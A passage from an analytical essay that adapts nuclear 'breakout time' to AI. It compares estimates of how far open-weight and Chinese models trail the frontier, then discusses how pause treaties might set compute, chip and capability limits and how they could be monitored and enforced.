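The argument for measuring relative position is that opponents adapt. Defenders with access to a frontier model can use it to find and fix weaknesses before followers can exploit them. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* treats the lag as preparation time for defenders. If they use this time well, a level of capability that would have been dangerous six months earlier is no longer dangerous when the follower reaches it. Companies competing for the same demanding customers, or armed forces using AI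 against each other, also care mostly about who is ahead.

The preparation argument is weaker when defenders act slowly, and many do. An October 2026 study listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. A follower's model was therefore good enough to exploit the delay between developers fixing a flaw and users receiving the fix.

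The best AI equivalent of the first bomb is probably a model that can do AI research by itself, since it would speed up all later progress. But the leader would presumably have one first and would speed up as well, so a follower that reached this threshold might still have to catch up. AI has several thresholds that matter for different purposes, and none that everyone would accept as the endpoint. An estimate of AI breakout time, including any that governments might use to set limits, therefore has to specify which capability the follower is trying to reach.

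### How far behind followers are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) has the newest figures for how many days open-weight models took to reach earlier frontier scores. On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177. The government institutes and Epoch have mostly found longer lags. CAISI published separate evaluations of two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, the second in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

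| Date | Who measured it | Follower | What the tests covered | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2026 | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Overall score | 3 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | Amazon Ergo | Overall score | 6 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Cyber skills | 6–7 months |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Open-weight models | Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
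| July 2026 | UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber skills | 4–7 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Overall score | About 6 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Best open-weight models | Overall score | 4 months |
| April 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall score | About 8 months |

Over a longer period, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. This differs from the lag between open-weight and closed models, since some Chinese models are closed and some open-weight models are American. The open-weight lag better indicates when anyone in the world could have a capability, while the Chinese lag is more useful for assessing competition between the two countries.

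It is hard to say whether followers are catching up. UK AISI's estimate of their lag in cyber capabilities fell from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 to 4 to 7 months. Epoch's estimate of the overall lag for open-weight models rose slightly, from an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025 to four months in early 2026.

These studies all look for an earlier frontier model that the follower matches, but they differ in what counts as a match. Epoch's overall estimate is the average of the daily lags from January 1 to May 28, 2026. For each day, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and measured the time since the leading model was last not significantly better than it.

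The "not significantly better" test is lenient toward followers. Epoch re-estimated the scores many times from resampled data and counted a follower as caught up if it beat the earlier leader in at least 5 percent of the samples. When Epoch instead required the follower's best-estimate score to be higher, the average lag rose from four months to six. Headlines reporting "four months" and "six months" could therefore be based on the same models and data.

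CAISI places models on one scale using item response theory, the method behind the ν-CLEAR measure of nuclear proficiency. Each additional 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. A model 400 points above one that solves half the tasks would solve about 91 percent of them.

The lag also depends on the day it is measured. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates it as the follower's release date minus the date when a closed model first reached the same score. The lag is shortest on release day, because it then grows by a day every day until the follower releases something better. Suppose a developer releases a model every six months, and each one is four months behind on release day. The developer's lag grows to ten months just before the next release and averages seven. When several open-weight developers release at different times, the lag of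 the best open-weight model available varies less.

A short lag can also go with a large gap in capability. When GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026, it matched the score GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier, by yaroslavvb's calculation. GLM-5.2 scored 51, while the leader, Claude Fable 5, already had 60.

### Why benchmark lag may misstate real lag

GLM-5.2 is a useful test case because so many people measured it. Its lag on the day of its release depends on the tests:

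| Tests | Closed model that GLM-5.2 matched | Lag at release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard coding benchmarks, according to its developer | Between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | 2 months or less |
| General index, according to yaroslavvb | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| Short cyber tasks, according to UK AISI | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| CAISI's overall score | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Simulated network attacks, according to UK AISI | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

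The lag was longest on the tests that required the most sustained independent work. UK AISI treats this as weaker evidence than the results from its short tasks, because it had fewer simulated networks to test on. It also couldn't tell whether GLM-5.2 had stalled because it lacked cyber skill or because it couldn't keep a long plan going.

Followers may also do better on public benchmarks because their developers tune models to them. *How far behind are open models* compared 9 public benchmarks with 8 private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Open models were roughly 4 to 6 months behind on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 fit this pattern. On a public software test, GLM-5.2 scored 75 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 81 percent. On a private test that CAISI wrote, they scored 42 and 78 percent. The gap could be wider on the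 private test partly because it is harder and separates models better, but CAISI also found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker on it than Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months old.

Easy tests hide gaps between models. On one of CAISI's mathematics benchmarks, GLM-5.2 scored 98 percent and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 95. On a test of developing software exploits, GLM-5.2 scored 21 and Mythos Preview scored 57. Analysts who include many nearly solved benchmarks will find the models about level. Switching to new benchmarks creates another problem. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) points out that every benchmark belongs to a particular era, so no single set can fairly compare models from several years.

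The reaction to Kimi K3 in July 2026 shows how much the choice can matter. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had beaten the top Anthropic and OpenAI models in front-end coding tests. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) found that it beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Taken at face value, those results are close to parity, but Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, suspected that Moonshot had tuned the model to benchmarks in a way that made it less general. Clark co-founded Anthropic, a competitor, but the government tests a week later gave his suspicion some support. On the exploit benchmark, the best American models achieved the most serious kind of break-in on 20 of 41 tasks on average, and Kimi K3 on none. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Kimi K3* estimated that the model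 was at least four months behind, with a median guess of six, which seems more reasonable than either parity or a year.

Changing the index can move a model just as far. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, revised its index in late October 2026 to add real software engineering, scientific research tasks and more private tests. Qi Ruifeng (2026), in a commentary for the Chinese site Ifeng, notes that the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, fell from fourth under the old version to twelfth under the new one, with a score of 47 against the leader's 65. Qi thinks the new tests are fairer because they reward long, difficult work over recall of facts.

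Every lag in these tables also starts from a model that outsiders could test. Leading companies don't always release their best models, for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, and Epoch warns that its estimate may therefore understate the gap. Followers can hold models back too, so the correction is:

**real lag = measured lag + leader's release delay − follower's release delay**

If the leader uses a model internally for three months before releasing it and the follower waits one month, a measured lag of six months is really eight. Outsiders rarely know either delay, and a model that a company never releases doesn't appear in the data.

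Some errors make the follower look further behind than it is. UK AISI did little to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so it thinks it slightly underestimated them. The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. A long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. A user who can afford many more attempts may get further than a comparison of equal attempts suggests. On balance, though, the published overall lags are probably too short, because of unreleased models and tuning to public tests.

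### What sets a follower's speed

Computing power is AI's closest equivalent to centrifuge capacity. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on it as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*. A developer with less computing power can't run as many experiments, train models as large or serve as many users.

Money doesn't remove the shortage at once. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated how long developers have to wait for computing power at different scales:

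| Way of getting computing power | Typical wait |
| --- | --- |
| Renting chips | Almost none |
| Buying tens of thousands of chips | About half a year |
| Building a data center | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data center or power plant | 2–3 years |
| Building an advanced chip factory | 4–5 years |

Epoch's rule of thumb is that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year. These waits resemble the set-up time in the nuclear formula, and a determined developer can sometimes shorten both. Elon Musk's xAI, for example, built its Colossus data center in 122 days.

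Renting chips is the fastest option, but others can cut off access. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 restricts Chinese companies' access to advanced American chips in overseas data centers. If Moonshot loses that access entirely, it expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). In the earlier example, doubling the release interval would raise the developer's average lag from seven months to ten, even if it were still only four months behind on each release day.

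Followers can partly make up for a shortage of computing power by using what they have more efficiently. In Epoch's data, Kimi K2.5 came within 2 points of GPT-5 less than six months later with about an eleventh of the training computation, though the computation figure for GPT-5 is speculative. A follower can use published research and open-weight models instead of repeating the work, and even a product released without explanation shows that a goal is achievable. The follower therefore wastes less effort on ideas that fail, which is one reason it can keep pace with much less computing power.

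Distillation is a more direct shortcut. A developer asks a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) says the practice could undercut American chip controls, because Chinese developers can use capabilities that their rivals have already paid to create. The House committee found that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities taken from American models, though it was arguing for penalties on distillation and so had a reason to emphasize the practice.

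OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to block distillation, and this may have slowed at least one follower. Z.ai planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but did not. A person familiar with the matter told the Business Times that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were partly responsible. This is one anonymous account of one model, and other causes may have contributed, but it suggests that distillation affects how fast followers move and that leaders can slow them by blocking it.

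If the follower's progress depends partly on the leader's, an analyst can't change the leader's speed in the formula without also changing the follower's. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, ask what the gap would look like if American companies slowed down. They divide Chinese capabilities into homegrown ones and those that depend on the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage, returning employees and the use of American models.

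The first example shows why the division matters. If the leader stopped improving, a follower 6 points behind and improving by 12 points a year would catch up in six months. Suppose 4 of those 12 points come from distillation. If the leader also blocked distillation, catching up would take nine months. Without a block, the follower would have no stronger model to distill from once it caught up, so its progress would slow to 8 points a year. It would then reach the threshold 3 points above the leader after ten and a half months, rather than the nine it would take at 12 points a year.

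A developer that stole a model's weights, the numbers the model learns in training, could run the model without training it. Stolen weights are more like the highly enriched uranium that China gave Pakistan than like the Khan network's centrifuges, because the expensive work is already done. The thief would still need enough chips and engineers to run a large model, but the leading Chinese developers have both.

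Stealing the leader's model weights shortens the distance a follower has to cover but may do little for its speed, because the weights don't include the leader's training methods or computing power. In the example, a follower that stole the leader's current model would have no lag and would reach the threshold in three months instead of nine. If it could advance only 8 points a year on its own, it would need four and a half months and would immediately start falling behind again. If both sides kept the theft secret, published lags wouldn't change until the thief released something.

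### When AI speeds up AI research

A better AI model can help its developer build the next model, whereas having more enriched uranium doesn't make centrifuges spin faster. When it does help, the developer's speed rises with capability, so dividing the remaining distance by today's speed overestimates breakout time. For example, a follower that needs to gain 10 points of capability and gains 10 points a year would take a year at constant speed. If its speed doubles after the first 5 points, those take six months and the last 5 take three, for a total of nine months.

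But the leader benefits first. Suppose both developers advance 12 points a year, the follower is 6 points behind, and any developer's speed doubles once it reaches the leader's present level. The leader now moves at 24 points a year, so it gains 12 points in the six months the follower takes to reach that level. The gap has then doubled from 6 points to 12, but an analyst who tracked only the lag would see no change, because the lag is still six months. Mowshowitz made the same point when he wrote that Kimi K3 was fewer months behind than earlier models, "but the months are denser now".

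Qi suspects that this process, often called recursive self-improvement, is helping American companies pull ahead again. Their computing power gives them an advantage here too, since automated researchers need chips to run on as well as chips for their experiments. The companies can also use their own unreleased models. But followers can pay to use the leaders' public models in their research, and tilmanr and Schaeffer count this among the ways the United States speeds up its competitors.

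Speed may also stop rising. Epoch expected in 2025 that longer waits for chips, power and data centers would slow the growth of computing power, and with it AI progress. A sensible estimate of a follower's time to a capability would therefore use several speeds: one that continues the recent trend, one that rises as models improve, and one that falls because the follower loses access to chips or to the leader's models. A follower 9 points from a threshold would need more than thirteen months at 8 points a year, nine months at 12, and under seven months at 16.

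## Using AI breakout time to set limits on development

Governments could also use breakout time to decide how far AI developers may go. The negotiators of the 2015 Iran deal chose a breakout time of about a year, then bargained over the limits on centrifuges and uranium that would achieve it. A proposal posted online in September 2026 would apply the same method to an AI pause. Negotiators would choose how long a violator should need to reach dangerous capability, then set limits on models and chips accordingly.

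Nobody could enforce such a limit today. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". They asked the US government to help build those tools but did not yet ask any company to slow down (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

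### Setting the limit in years

The limit on AI development has to sit well below the danger point, at a level from which a skilled and well-funded team would still need the chosen breakout time to build a dangerous model. The simplest rule, banning only dangerous models, would allow a model just below that point. According to the proposal, such a model could be harmless in itself and still leave a violator with very little left to do. Better models also speed up AI research, so the last stretch would probably be the fastest.

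The Iran deal had the same feature, since it capped enrichment far below weapon grade.

Suppose, with invented figures, that dangerous capability starts at 100 points on some test. A violator would take 12 months to get from 60 to 70 points, 9 months from 70 to 80, 6 from 80 to 90 and 3 from 90 to 100. The table shows the total time needed to reach 100 points from each level, and the effect of also halving the violator's chips.

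| Best model allowed | Breakout time | Half the chips, if that halves research speed | Half the chips, if speed falls by only 30 percent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 points | 30 months | 60 months | 42 months |
| 70 points | 18 months | 36 months | 25 months |
| 80 points | 9 months | 18 months | 13 months |
| 90 points | 3 months | 6 months | 4 months |

The last column follows the economist Li Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) in assuming that research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so a developer needs four times the chips to go twice as fast.

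For a breakout time of two years, negotiators in this example could allow models up to 65 points. Halving the chips would let them raise the limit to 77 points if speed halved too, but only to 71 on Gan's assumption. The September proposal relies on this kind of trade. It suggests, as an illustration, that a pause allowing OpenAI's GPT-6 might have the same breakout time as one allowing an older model, Claude Fable 5.0, and twice as many chips. The real exchange rate could be much worse.

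The author proposes a target breakout time of at least two to three years, and counts AI as dangerous if it can improve itself without human help or enable biological attacks on people. One year would be enough for slow institutions to react, but estimates of AI progress are so uncertain that the author wants a wide margin. Governments would still have time if a three-year estimate turned out to be one year, but they might not if a one-year estimate turned out to be four months.

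The author doesn't mention another reason to want more than Iran's one year. That year covered only producing the material for a bomb, whereas a developer that trained a dangerous model could probably start using it almost at once.

The author estimates that fully self-improving AI is one to two years away at current rates, so the two-year breakout target can't be met without reversing some progress. To do this, the proposal would destroy the weights of some existing models, including at least GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. But this can't set anyone back further than the best open-weight models, which the author estimates are six to eight months behind. Adding those months gives a breakout time of roughly 18 to 32 months, or less if a violator could repeat the leaders' work faster than they did it. Reaching two years with any confidence would therefore require cuts in chips too.

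The limit would also fall when circumstances changed. In the author's example, the best permitted model is 20 percent more powerful than the one before it, and someone leaks a method that makes AI development 20 percent more efficient. The authority running the pause might then order the newer model destroyed. If someone released the weights of a model above the limit, the authority could not recall every copy, so it would cut the number of chips that anyone may hold.

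The Iran deal had no such mechanism, and could have used one once Iran had learned to run better centrifuges.

### Setting the limit in computation

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), all at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote the most detailed draft of an AI pause, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It proposes limits on the number of calculations used to train a model, but doesn't start from a breakout time. The agreement, led by the United States and China, is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, AI that surpasses people at every mental task, until it can be done safely.

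| Training run | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Below 10<sup>22</sup> operations | Allowed without approval |
| 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> operations | Allowed with approved methods, if American and Chinese inspectors at the site both agree |
| Above 10<sup>24</sup> operations | Banned |
| Further training of a finished model, above 10<sup>23</sup> operations | Banned |

Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit capability directly, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. They instead set a ceiling on training compute, slightly below the frontier of August 2025. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train.

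To enforce the ceiling, governments would locate the world's AI chips. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which cost about $500,000 together in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored data center. Finding the chips would take time, so the draft sets a timetable:

| Cluster size, in H100s | Time to reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations | Goal for finding such clusters | How easy they are to find |
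| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | About 3 hours | Day 1 | Easy |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 | Probably easy |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Unclear |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | Becoming difficult |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Difficult |

Under these goals, inspectors should find each cluster at about the time it could finish training a model at the ceiling. The largest group of chips that may stay unmonitored would need two years to reach it.

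But those two years are not a breakout time to dangerous capability. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10<sup>24</sup> operations by mid-2025, and the draft lets people go on using them. A violator would start from the best of these models, not from nothing. The calculation would look more like this:

**AI breakout time = operations still needed ÷ (number of chips × operations per chip per year) + time for set-up and research**

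Suppose a violator still needed 10<sup>27</sup> operations, an invented figure. At the speeds in the draft, 16 chips would take 2,000 years, 10,000 would take about three years and 100,000 would take about four months. The chip rules would make a small secret project hopeless, but they would do little to slow a government that openly took over its largest data centers. Scher and colleagues accept that their detection methods can't prevent an open violation, so they rely on other countries' responses, from sanctions up to sabotage or military strikes on data centers as a last resort.

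To replace the invented figure with a real one, an analyst would need to know how much computation a dangerous model takes with the best available methods, and how much of that computation existing models already save. The analyst would also have to judge how many chips a violator could gather, what research remains, and how much of that research AI could do by itself. The number of chips is the easiest of these to find out. No figure for the others is as solid as the 5,000 SWU that Heinonen used for Iran.

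Scher and colleagues define breakout time as the time from starting to build superintelligence to succeeding. They admit that leaving chips in place shortens it. If the world scrapped its AI chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more. They doubt that the extra time is worth giving up the benefits of AI, and prefer to track chips and limit production if stocks grow too large.

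### Would limiting computation slow AI down?

A cap on computation gets weaker as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year. After six years at that rate, 16 chips could do what takes more than 11,000 today. Single discoveries can also bring sudden jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, gave about two years' worth of progress at once.

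Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, likewise expects AI to keep improving under a cap, through better data and algorithms. The draft agreement therefore also bans research into more efficient training, better AI chips and entirely new kinds of AI. This ban is probably the hardest part of the agreement to verify. Governments could interview many of the around 5,000 technical staff at the leading companies, but a few people with ordinary computers could work on a new approach unnoticed.

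*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much AI would be delayed if computing power grew more slowly. It measures capability by time horizon, which is how long a person would take to do the software tasks that a model can complete with a given reliability. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon at 50 percent reliability doubled about every seven months.

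In their model, time horizons depend on the computation used in training and on the quality of the algorithms. Algorithms improve when developers run experiments, which also takes computing power. Because computing power and time horizons both grew at steady rates, the model gives a simple rule:

**future growth in time horizons = future growth in computing power × (past growth in time horizons ÷ past growth in computing power)**

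If computing power grew half as fast, time horizons would double every 14 months instead of every seven. Whitfill and colleagues applied the rule to OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. AI that succeeds at month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 percent reliability, the delay relative to the trend would be seven years.

The evidence for the rule is limited. Whitfill and colleagues checked part of it on two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose algorithms stayed the same while computation varied. Time horizons rose with computation roughly as predicted, but leveled off somewhat at the top. If that leveling off is real, the delays would be longer, with week-long tasks at 50 percent reliability coming seven years late instead of two.

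The model assumes that progress in algorithms depends on computing power and not on research labor. This rules out AI speeding up its own development without more chips, which the September proposal is designed to guard against. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude was writing the large majority of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, according to Nolan. This doesn't refute the model, because faster coding might not help much if researchers are mostly waiting for experiments. But if AIs doing research can make up for missing chips, limits on chips will provide less time than the model implies.

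Even if the assumption holds, the model doesn't give a breakout time, because it describes developers who slow down together, whereas a violator would ignore the cap. In the model, even a complete freeze on computing power wouldn't stop progress. Developers could keep running experiments on the chips they had, so algorithms would keep improving, though at a declining rate.

### A pause that gets weaker with time

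If companies keep adding chips during a pause, breakout time shrinks even while everyone obeys. Gan models two rival countries that both pause, with the follower six months behind. Computing power keeps doubling every six months, so a follower that starts cheating later has more of it. To overtake the leader, which is still paused, the follower would need 12 months if it started cheating at the beginning of the pause, 8.6 months if it started after a year, and 5.7 months if it started after two years.

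If inspectors took ten months to notice cheating, they would give the leader two months' warning at the start of the pause, but a year later their warning would come too late. Gan estimates that after about 19 months, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost more than the pause was worth to either country. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend this period to almost 32 months.

These figures are illustrations, and they measure the time to overtake a rival rather than the time to reach dangerous capability. But any breakout time that depends on chips would also shrink as the number of chips grew. To prevent this, negotiators would have to cap the number of chips or lower the permitted level of AI as the number grew.

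### Comparing the inputs

The case for borrowing from nuclear arms control depends on whether AI inputs are as easy to count and limit as nuclear ones. Some AI inputs are easier to count and limit, and others are harder.

| Input | Nuclear programs | AI development | Easier to limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Progress so far | Inspectors can weigh uranium and measure its enrichment | Test scores don't convert reliably into months | Nuclear |
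| Existing machines | Before the 2025 strikes, Iran had about 20,000 centrifuges, mostly at known sites | Chips are spread around the world, including perhaps 100,000 to 1 million H100s smuggled into China | Nuclear |
| The product | A country that ships its uranium abroad no longer has it | Anyone with access can copy a model's weights | Nuclear |
| Know-how | Limits can't remove it | Limits can't remove it | Neither |
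| Large hidden sites | Small centrifuge plants can make bomb material and are hard to find | Clusters of 10,000 chips or more are hard to hide | AI |
| Supply of new machines | Khan's network could buy parts in many countries | A few companies make essential parts and equipment | AI |

AI models are easy to copy, which is a serious problem for the September proposal. Under the Iran deal, inspectors could confirm that the stock of enriched uranium had fallen to 300 kg. With AI, inspectors could watch a company delete a model, but they could not prove that nobody had kept a copy. The draft agreement mostly avoids this problem by controlling chips and not restricting existing models.

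But that solution has become weaker since 2025. When Scher and colleagues wrote their draft, they did not expect running existing models to bring superintelligence much closer. They warned that waiting would make monitoring harder, because inspectors can detect the training of a new model more easily than they can tell how someone is using an old one. By September 2026, the proposal's author thought GPT-6 could greatly speed up AI research.

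Large data centers are hard to conceal because they use so much electricity. One H100 draws 700 watts, about as much as an average American home, and a few hundred thousand of these chips use as much as a small city. Satellites can detect the buildings, their waste heat and their power lines. For smaller clusters, authorities would need sales records, interviews, whistleblowers and inspections.

Inspectors would also have to check what known chips are doing. Training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so one option is to allow only slow connections. Inspectors could also use cameras, measure electricity use or rerun some of the work an operator had declared.

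The draft would give inspectors access to a suspected hidden site within 24 hours, compared with up to 24 days under the Iran deal. However, both the United States and China would have to approve each inspection, so either could block one on its own territory. The other would then have to rely on its own intelligence, much as governments now do with Iran.

In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, Brundage expects inspectors to do well with the ten largest data centers and much less well with the largest hundred or thousand. He also thinks it could be very difficult to tell whether a company had turned off an important safety feature that was slowing its automated research. That change, like the decision to build a bomb, might leave little for an inspector to see.

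The analogy is strongest for the chip supply chain. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. It makes about 60 of them a year, priced at $200 million to $400 million each. The Taiwanese company TSMC produces around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips. Governments could monitor these two companies far more easily than they could monitor the many firms that supplied Khan's network. But controls on new chips don't affect those already sold, so a pause would require both supply controls and a search for existing chips.

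### Could a moving limit hold a treaty together?

Brundage thinks AI breakout times could conceivably be hours, minutes or even seconds if a small change were enough to make a system dangerous, though he isn't sure this is likely. The September proposal addresses this by setting a long target breakout time, which would allow for an estimate that was wrong by a factor of three but not by a factor of a thousand. Breakout time is still useful for comparing two possible sets of limits, as it was for Iran.

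Lowering the limit whenever methods improve makes technical sense, but it would be very hard to negotiate. Suppose American companies have the newest permitted model and Chinese companies have only the one before it. If someone leaks a better method, the American companies have to destroy their best model and the Chinese companies lose nothing. China would have a reason to leak methods. Cutting everyone's chips by the same percentage would spread the losses more evenly, though the country with more chips would still lose more.

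The draft agreement would let the head of its technical body change the limits on training and chips immediately in an emergency, but only for 30 days. After that, either the United States or China could veto the change. The veto protects both countries from rules they never accepted, but it also means that a tighter limit could last beyond 30 days only if the country it hurt most agreed to it.

Finke found that none of the comparable treaties he examined, including the NPT and the Paris climate agreement, set specific conditions under which the whole treaty would lapse. For AI, he recommends fixed limits for a set period, during which a new organization would work out the conditions for relaxing them. He points out that countries are more likely to break an agreement that leaves them too little control.

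A fixed limit is easier to agree on, but by Scher and colleagues' figures it would become much weaker within a few years. A better compromise would be to negotiate the formula in advance, such as a set cut in chips for each measured improvement in efficiency. Countries would still argue about the measurements, but they would not have to renegotiate the treaty after every discovery.

Countries could also leave the agreement, but the draft would require 12 months' notice, during which they would have to give up or disable their large chip clusters. Finke suggests four months' notice, because a country outside the agreement could catch up quickly and members would need to respond. The fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about four months. The shorter notice period would, however, give the remaining members much less time to react to a departure.

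According to the September proposal, the Iran deal collapsed for reasons that had little to do with its design. That is largely true, but good design did not prevent the collapse. After two wars, Acton put the chance of an Iranian bomb within three years at 50 percent (Bateman and Acton, 2026, *Iran Will Probably Still Get Nukes*).

An AI pause would also be harder to enforce against its most important members. Iran faced much stronger countries that could punish it for cheating, whereas the United States and China could not easily force each other to comply. In Gan's model, the main punishment for cheating is that the other country restarts its own development. But a country that joined the pause because it feared a catastrophe might not want to restart. In one version of the model, a race would carry an 80 percent risk of catastrophe, and for the first six months the leader would rather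 stay paused than restart. Its threat to restart would not be believable, so no amount of monitoring could deter the follower from cheating.
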